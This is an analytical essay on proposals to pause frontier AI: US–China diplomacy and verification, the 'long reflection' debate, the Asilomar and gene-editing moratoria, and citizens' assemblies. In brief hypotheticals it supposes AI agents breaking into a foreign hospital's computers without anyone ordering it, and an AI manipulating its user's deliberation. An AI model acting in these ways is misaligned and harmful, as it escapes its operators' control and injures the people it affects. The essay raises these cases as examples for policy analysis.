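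Some proposed rules would be much easier to check than others. A cap on the largest pre-training runs resembles the 1963 ban, because outsiders can see the buildings that such runs need. Amodei's proposed waiting period is more like a ban on underground tests, because a model writing code for the next model looks much the same from outside as one writing code for a bank. Only someone inside the company could tell the difference. That is a good reason for embedded evaluators, but it is hard to imagine either government accepting evaluators from the other. A broader agreement would also require inspectors to see more, which would strengthen Hodak's objection about surveillance.

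### Where Washington and Beijing stand

Neither government has agreed to slow down. The day after Amodei's essay of 12 September, Trump told reporters that America was leading China, that he wanted to "keep it that way", and that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*.

China's reaction to the essay was hostile. One of the harshest phrases, "Cold War playbook", came from an editorial in the *Global Times*, a state-run newspaper, rather than from the government itself, according to the Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026). The foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, complained of fearmongering and "vicious competition", and Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026) quotes him calling for the "open and inclusive development of AI". Stan (2026), in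 *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that the commerce ministry called the essay further proof that America wanted "technological hegemony".

Amodei asked China to cooperate in slowing down, but in the same essay he asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and the machines that make them, to crack down on smuggling, and to stop Chinese companies from renting computers abroad. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese commentator on technology policy, objected that Amodei wanted to restrain China while openly trying to widen America's lead. Xiang has a point, because in the two-player game Amodei's requests look like asking a rival to accept a score close to 0.

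Amodei's reasoning makes sense for the country in front. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, a race is most likely when the two sides are level, so a bigger lead makes it safer for the leader to slow down. But in the same model, a bigger lead can leave the trailing country with a reason to race. Chip controls may therefore make America more willing to pause and China less willing. That month, American agencies had also accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to copy American models by extracting their abilities. Each government so had a recent reason to believe the other would cheat.

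Despite this, when Xi visited Washington in late September 2026, the two countries set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for telling each other about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the White House wrote "Super Intelligence" and Beijing wrote "AI". The White House now uses "Super Intelligence" for all AI, so the dialogue's title doesn't mean that the two countries are negotiating about machines far more capable than people.

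On 10 November Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said he expected the United States and China to compare methods of testing advanced models before release. He also said they should have "no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) points out that nothing in the arrangement commits either side to slow down.

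Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports Bessent as saying they agreed that AI should not act on its own in major military operations. That would rule out one dangerous use of AI without affecting how fast anyone trains it. Washington had tightened its export controls days earlier, and China's commerce ministry had threatened to retaliate. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that Beijing promised more cooperation on AI, but that neither side announced a breakthrough.

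Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September agreement may be close to the most that relations between America and China allow. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, he says America is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. In the model of Roussel and his colleagues, that is a bad position for negotiating a pause.

The incident channel might still change how dangerous each government believes AI to be. Suppose an American company's agents broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, and Washington told Beijing that nobody had ordered them to. Both governments would have a reason to raise their estimate of *p*, without learning how good the other's best model was. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that the channel would likely be used if an agent got into another country's systems without permission.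 But first, he said, each government would have to make its own companies report such incidents, and the two would have to agree on which ones were serious enough to pass on.

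## Whether more time would lead to better choices

Even if every company and government kept to a ten-year pause, people might finish it no clearer about what they want from AI. Amodei hopes that slowing down will give society time for public deliberation, but somebody would have to organise that deliberation. Philosophers have thought about how a civilisation might use such time, though mostly over far longer periods than Congress is considering. Scientists and governments have tried shorter pauses and organised discussions, with mixed results.

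### The long reflection

The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill think humanity should spend a long time working out what is valuable before doing anything it can't undo. They call this the long reflection. In his book *The Precipice*, quoted in *What is existential security?*, Ord makes it the second of three phases in what he calls a grand strategy for humanity. People would first reach "existential security", meaning that the risk of extinction or other permanent ruin is low and stays low. They would then reflect, and try to achieve humanity's full potential only after that.

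The main argument for reflecting is that people have often been confidently wrong about morality. In *The Long Reflection*, Ord (2020) describes a clear decline in persecution over the centuries but also points to the injustices people inflict on billions of farm animals. MacAskill's favourite example is Aristotle, who was brilliant and cared a great deal about ethics, yet defended slavery because he thought some people couldn't live well without it. In 2018 interviews collected in *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020), MacAskill says we are probably making mistakes as bad as Aristotle's.

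MacAskill imagines 10 billion people debating for 10,000 years. He says the Earth has at least half a billion years left, so the debate would be like a woman who lives to 80 spending 14 hours deciding what to do with her life. In another interview he suggested a million years, which would be about two months of her life.

Technology could keep improving during the reflection. MacAskill expects people to have far more powerful technology by then, and perhaps to have ended poverty. Only irreversible choices would have to wait. For example, doctors could use a new malaria vaccine at once, because they could stop if it turned out to be a mistake, but launching self-copying space probes would have to wait because nobody could call them back.

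People might still disagree after 10,000 years. MacAskill suggests they could then compromise, since the universe is big enough for different groups to live by different values. Alternatively, they could divide the universe equally at the start and let everyone trade. He guesses each person would get about a thousand galaxies. He prefers to reflect first because many people might otherwise miss the right answer. If well-informed people with plenty of time never agreed, he would begin to suspect there wasn't one.

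### Why reflection is different from a pause now

Most proposed pauses are meant to make people safe, whereas the long reflection starts once they are safe. The AI Futures Project, a research group known for a grim forecast it published in 2025, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040 so that the world is ready for it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). That delay would come before existential security, while MacAskill's reflection would come after it, when people already had "vast intelligence" to help them.

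The long reflection may therefore start too late to settle whether anyone should build superintelligence. The chance to discuss it for 10,000 years afterwards wouldn't satisfy someone who objects that nobody asked them first.

People might also have to make permanent choices to become safe. Suppose a government can stop terrorists from building a virus only by watching everyone all the time. Its citizens would be safe, but people who grew up under constant surveillance might be afraid to question it.

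Lukas Gloor, who writes about preventing extreme suffering, has another objection, which MichaelA quotes. He is responding to people who say that humanity should concentrate on surviving and leave moral questions to its wiser descendants. Gloor argues that if wise and careful people end up in control, most of the terrible futures will already have been avoided. He thinks suffering is more likely to come from events that get out of hand before anyone has reflected. So people can't put off thinking about what could go wrong just because a long reflection may come later.

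Ord's strategy rests on the principle that people should think before doing something they can't undo. That principle applies to superintelligence now, but it supports a pause only if people use the pause to think.

### The government that reflection would need

The economist Robin Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, argues that people can't postpone only the irreversible changes, because most of those come from many small choices rather than one big one. For example, most people in rich countries came to live in cities and have one or two children because millions of families made their own choices, and after a few decades the change would have been extremely hard to reverse. A government would need much more power to prevent all such changes for centuries than to prevent only nuclear war.

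Hanson also fears that the reflection would never end. People would get used to an unchanging world and might come to think it ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going indefinitely by refusing to agree.

Defenders of the idea reply that the authorities would need to forbid only a few things that are irreversible even in principle, such as launching the probes, and could let everything else change. Hanson answers that people could reverse almost anything short of extinction if they were willing to devote enough resources to it, so it is hard to say what to forbid. This objection doesn't seem decisive, because governments already make such distinctions when, for instance, they restrict the dumping of radioactive waste at sea without freezing the rest of the economy.

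With a short list, though, people would keep changing while they reflected, partly because of the technologies they were trying to judge. A generation that grew up with AI companions might approve of them more than its grandparents did. It would be hard to tell whether the younger people had learned something or had just got used to the companions.

*For A Deep Reflection*, a 2026 essay, reports that Ord has explained he didn't intend the long reflection as an exact proposal. The essay also calls a thousand-year freeze untenable. Hanson's worry about vetoes is relevant to much shorter pauses too, because a determined minority could try to block the consensus that the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence requires.

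### Competition during the reflection

People would keep competing even if they agreed to take time to think. Christiano worries in *decoupling deliberation from competition* that competition pushes people to adopt whichever ideology spreads best and to trust whichever AI is available first. He wants them to have the time and safety to work out what they actually believe.

Christiano imagines two rivals, Alice and Bob. They could agree to stop competing until they knew what they wanted, but this would mean halting economic growth as well as war, since whoever grew faster would have an advantage later. He calls that "a tall order". He would rather separate competing from deciding what to want. Alice and Bob would each have an AI that made money for them and kept them safe, while they took as long as they liked to think. Once Alice and Bob had made up their minds, the AIs would use what they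 had gained to carry out their owners' wishes.

This works only if the AIs are trustworthy, so it can't replace a pause that people need because they can't yet make such AIs. Even with trustworthy AIs, Alice would have to talk to other people to think well, and Bob's AI could use those conversations to manipulate her. Christiano doesn't expect a clean solution. He also finds it "scary" to lose competition as a check on foolish ideas. If a businesswoman believes nonsense, she may lose customers and change her mind, but if her AI protected her wealth whatever she believed, she might never have a reason to reconsider.

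Wei Dai, whose comments inspired part of Christiano's essay, is more pessimistic. He suspects that good habits of argument spread largely because societies with them became rich and powerful, and others had to copy those habits or be conquered. Without that pressure, beliefs might drift like fashions in clothes, with people adopting opinions to show which group they belong to.

Dai thinks people could easily lose more than half of the future's potential value by reasoning badly, or by telling their AIs to lock in beliefs that someone had talked them into. Christiano guesses the loss will be about 20%, half of it through mistakes that the wisest people alive today could avoid. Both figures are guesses, but even Christiano's is higher than the median chance of catastrophe in Grace's survey of AI researchers.

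Christiano worries less about drift than about people fixing their views too early. A man of 25 might tell his AI to hold him to his political party's beliefs for the rest of his life, and at 40 he might be unable to cancel the instruction. Christiano would restrict some such binding commitments, though he admits this is paternalistic.

### Reflection with the help of superintelligence

*For A Deep Reflection* argues that AI could do most of the thinking. Once AI can automate intellectual work, people might make more progress with its help in a few years than they could alone in a thousand. This would answer much of Hanson's objection, because nobody would have to keep the world from changing for centuries.

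MacAskill has moved in the same direction. In a January 2026 Forethought essay, *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, he treats the long reflection as only one version of what he calls "viatopia", a state of society from which people are likely to reach an excellent future even though they don't yet know what it will be. He says the reflection might not take long, because superintelligence could do a lot of thinking quickly.

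The essay on deep reflection explains why choosing the right moral theory matters so much. Totalism adds up everyone's welfare, while a critical-level theory adds up how far each life's welfare is above or below some threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1 and a civilisation creates a trillion minds, each with a welfare of 0.5. This is a gain of half a trillion under totalism but a loss of half a trillion under the critical-level theory. A civilisation that used the wrong theory could therefore make the universe worse through a million years of hard work.

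An AI that helps people choose their values already has values from its training, so AIs from two companies might lead the same user to different conclusions. To that extent, deep reflection with such an AI assumes an answer to the question it is meant to settle, which is what values people should choose.

In 2018, MacAskill said it would be "quite a reckless thing" to have obedient AIs work out what is right and then do it. He wanted AIs to offer arguments, and perhaps new kinds of experience, while people made the judgments or handed them over very gradually. This would help, because people can often learn from an adviser whose values they don't share. A juror can weigh a lawyer's argument without trusting the lawyer, but she has to be able to follow it. A superintelligence might produce an argument that no human could follow. A computer can check a proof that is too long for mathematicians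 to read, but it can't check whether a moral premise is true.

People could compare advice from rival companies' AIs and treat disagreement as a warning. Agreement among the AIs would be weaker evidence than agreement among people who had thought independently, because companies train their models on much of the same human writing.

A reader of *For A Deep Reflection* also made the good objection that long chains of reasoning go wrong unless people check them against experience. If each step of an argument has a 98% chance of being right, the chance that 50 steps are all right is only about 36%. AI might make fewer mistakes at each step, but it can't speed up experience. It would still take about 20 years to learn how children turned out if AIs had taught them from birth.

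MacAskill's way station leaves room for such experiments. In *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* (Wiblin, 2026), he compares it to the convention that wrote the American constitution in 1787, which locked in a way of making decisions rather than a particular outcome. He wants power to be widely shared, partly because a dictator has nobody to argue with and so would probably be bad at reflecting. But no woman or enslaved person took part in the convention, and for 20 years the constitution it wrote prevented Congress from banning the slave trade. So it matters who takes part at the start, even if nobody fixes an outcome.

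Deep reflection seems most promising for factual questions that people need to answer before deciding what to do, such as which machines can suffer. It requires a superintelligence, so it can't help anyone decide whether to build one. During a pause, people could at most use existing models to reflect on a smaller scale.

### What biologists did with their pauses

In July 1974, Paul Berg and ten other American scientists published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, a letter about the new technique of joining DNA from different organisms. They asked biologists everywhere to put off certain experiments, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics, until someone had assessed the dangers. As far as anyone knows, biologists complied, although no law required it.

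Seven months later, about 150 people, most of them scientists, met for four days at Asilomar in California. They decided that most of the work could resume if laboratories took precautions that matched the risk. For riskier experiments, for example, researchers would use weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside the laboratory. They agreed to keep postponing the most dangerous experiments. In 1976 the American government turned these ideas into rules for the research it funded, and it relaxed them over the following years as the feared accidents did not happen.

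The biologists used their time well because they had a narrow question, they were the people who could answer it, and they wanted to get back to work. But the organisers kept biological weapons, gene therapy and most ethical questions off the agenda, so the biologists never discussed whether people should redesign living things or who would own the results.

Courts and companies settled the question of ownership instead. Nobody asked the public, though it might have chosen the same thing. Stanford University applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, while the moratorium was still in force. In 1980 the Supreme Court ruled five to four that people could patent living organisms, and four months later Genentech, which used the technique to make drugs, sold shares to the public.

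Cambridge, Massachusetts, took a more democratic approach. In the summer of 1976, when Harvard planned a laboratory for the riskier experiments, the city council called for a halt and appointed a panel of residents from outside the field, including a structural engineer, a nurse and the head of a heating-oil company. They heard evidence from both sides for months, and in January 1977 they recommended allowing the research with somewhat stricter precautions than the government required. The council wrote the recommendation into law within weeks. The panel shows that ordinary people can handle a technical question when officials are waiting for their answer, although the council had asked them only about safety.

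Gene editing that would affect a person's descendants is closer to the question of what AI is for, because many people would object to it even if it were safe. In December 2015, the organisers of an international summit in Washington said it would be irresponsible to use such editing to make babies until scientists had shown that it was safe and there was "broad societal consensus" that the proposed use was appropriate. The organisers didn't say how to measure this consensus or who would declare it.

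Three years later the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls while they were embryos, and a court later sent him to prison. In *Adopt a moratorium on heritable genome editing* (2019), Lander, Baylis and colleagues proposed a fixed ban of perhaps five years. After that, a country could allow a particular use if it gave notice, discussed the plan with other countries for about two years, and judged that its own citizens broadly agreed. Their proposal was much more precise than the 2015 statement, but governments didn't adopt it.

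In 2020 an international commission said the technique wasn't yet safe enough, and described the serious inherited diseases doctors might use it for first. In 2023 a third summit concluded that using it was still unacceptable. In May 2025, three organisations of gene-therapy researchers and companies called for a ten-year moratorium. After ten years of debate, the experts had agreed that nobody should use the technique yet, and had some idea of which uses might come first. They hadn't decided whether anyone should ever use it, and no institution had the job of deciding.

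Delaying heritable human gene editing still did some good. Dozens of countries prohibit the practice, and He Jiankui's experiment, which produced gene-edited babies, remains an exception. But people can edit genes in a small clinic, while frontier AI needs data centres that cost billions, so a developer who ignored an AI pause would probably be easier to catch.

### What happens when the public deliberates

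An ordinary opinion poll records what people think about a subject before they have studied it. In a deliberative poll, organisers survey a representative group, give its members balanced information and time to discuss it, and then survey them again. A citizens' assembly usually has fewer members and more time, and it writes recommendations.

Ireland has the best-known example of an assembly that influenced a major decision. In 2016 its parliament asked 99 randomly chosen citizens and a judge to consider several questions, including the constitution's near-total ban on abortion. They spent five weekends on abortion, and 64% of those voting wanted to allow it for any reason, at least early in pregnancy. A parliamentary committee then studied their report, and in May 2018, 66% of voters chose to remove the ban. The assembly's view was close to that of the public, who hadn't attended the meetings.

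Forums about AI, and forums that use AI, have had much less influence.

| Forum | Participants | Subject | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgian citizens' panel, 2024 | 60 randomly chosen residents, over three weekends | How Europe should use and govern AI | Recommendations to ministers |
| Meta and Stanford University, 2023 | 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, online | How chatbots should advise and treat their users | Advice that Meta was free to ignore |
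| Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans, online | What rules a chatbot should follow | An experimental model that Anthropic trained on the rules |
| Google DeepMind's mediation study, 2024 | More than 5,000 people in Britain, in small groups | Political questions, such as the voting age | A research paper |
| Bowling Green, Kentucky, 2025 | Nearly 8,000 residents, online | The future of the area | Ideas for local planners |

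The Belgian panel most resembled Ireland's, but it finished in April 2024, after European governments and the European Parliament had agreed on the EU's AI Act. Its members could influence how officials applied the law, but not its content.

Participants in the Meta forum were generally more positive about AI after the discussions than before. They may have learned that some of their fears were exaggerated, or they may have been swayed by the briefing materials. Stanford's researchers had experts from outside Meta vet those materials, but Meta chose the subject, so participants could say, for example, whether a chatbot should remember earlier conversations, but not whether Meta should build a more powerful one. In 2025 the same Stanford team organised a forum on AI agents for several companies, including Meta, Oracle and PayPal.

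Anthropic's experiment had the most direct effect on an AI system. Participants proposed more than 1,000 rules and voted on them. The resulting set overlapped by roughly half with Anthropic's own rules, and the company then trained a small model to follow the public's version. This shows that a developer can turn public deliberation into training instructions.

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes a test of an AI mediator at Google DeepMind. Each person wrote an opinion, and the AI drafted a statement that it predicted the whole group would accept. People criticised the draft, and the AI revised it. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards.

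In Bowling Green, residents submitted about 4,000 ideas and voted on them more than a million times, and an AI system from Google summarised the results. No human team could have read all of that quickly. AI could therefore make it practical to consult millions of people about AI, even without superintelligence. But a mediator that chooses the wording has some power over the result, and in both cases the technology came from a company with a stake in the future of AI. It would be safer for an independent group to run the system and publish every draft.

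None of these forums asked whether companies should build superintelligence or how long they should wait. So there is good evidence that ordinary people can deliberate about difficult subjects, but very little evidence of what they would decide on this one.

### A question, an authority and an end

The pauses and forums that led to decisions had a clear question. "What is AI for?" is too vague for an assembly to answer, since its members could talk for years without disagreeing about anything specific. It would be easier to answer whether the law should let a company build an AI that designs its own successors without human approval. An assembly should also treat whether people want such a system as a separate question from whether it is safe. When biologists discussed only safety at Asilomar, they found an answer, and the other questions went to the courts.

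Somebody with the power to act on the answer also has to want it. Cambridge's council and Ireland's parliament both asked for advice that they could turn into law. In France, President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a 150-member assembly on climate change "without filter", but he rejected some, and his government weakened others. To prevent this, a law could require Congress to vote on an assembly's recommendations within six months.

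No such authority exists for the whole world. *Viatopia and Buy-In* says that persuading everyone involved is perhaps the main challenge for deep reflection. An American assembly could decide only for Americans, though other governments could put the same question to their own citizens. Even in China, officials in Zeguo, a township in Zhejiang province, used a deliberative poll in 2005 to choose which public works to build.

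Finally, a pause needs a rule for how it ends, including what happens if people can't agree. If the restrictions expire on a fixed date unless lawmakers renew them, companies that want to resume only have to stall the renewal. If they last until everyone agrees to lift them, Hanson's small group can keep them forever. Lawmakers could avoid both problems by voting every two years on whether to continue, with a simple majority deciding.

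None of the leading proposals has all of this. The Sanders–Casar bill has Congress's authority behind it but gives the public no say in when its pause ends. The 2025 Statement does include a public say, but it doesn't name an authority. The AI Futures Project's proposal at least includes a date. Ireland took about 18 months to go from its citizens' assembly's first meeting on abortion to the referendum. A country could therefore answer one well-chosen question about AI within the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for, if someone had prepared the assembly before the pause began.
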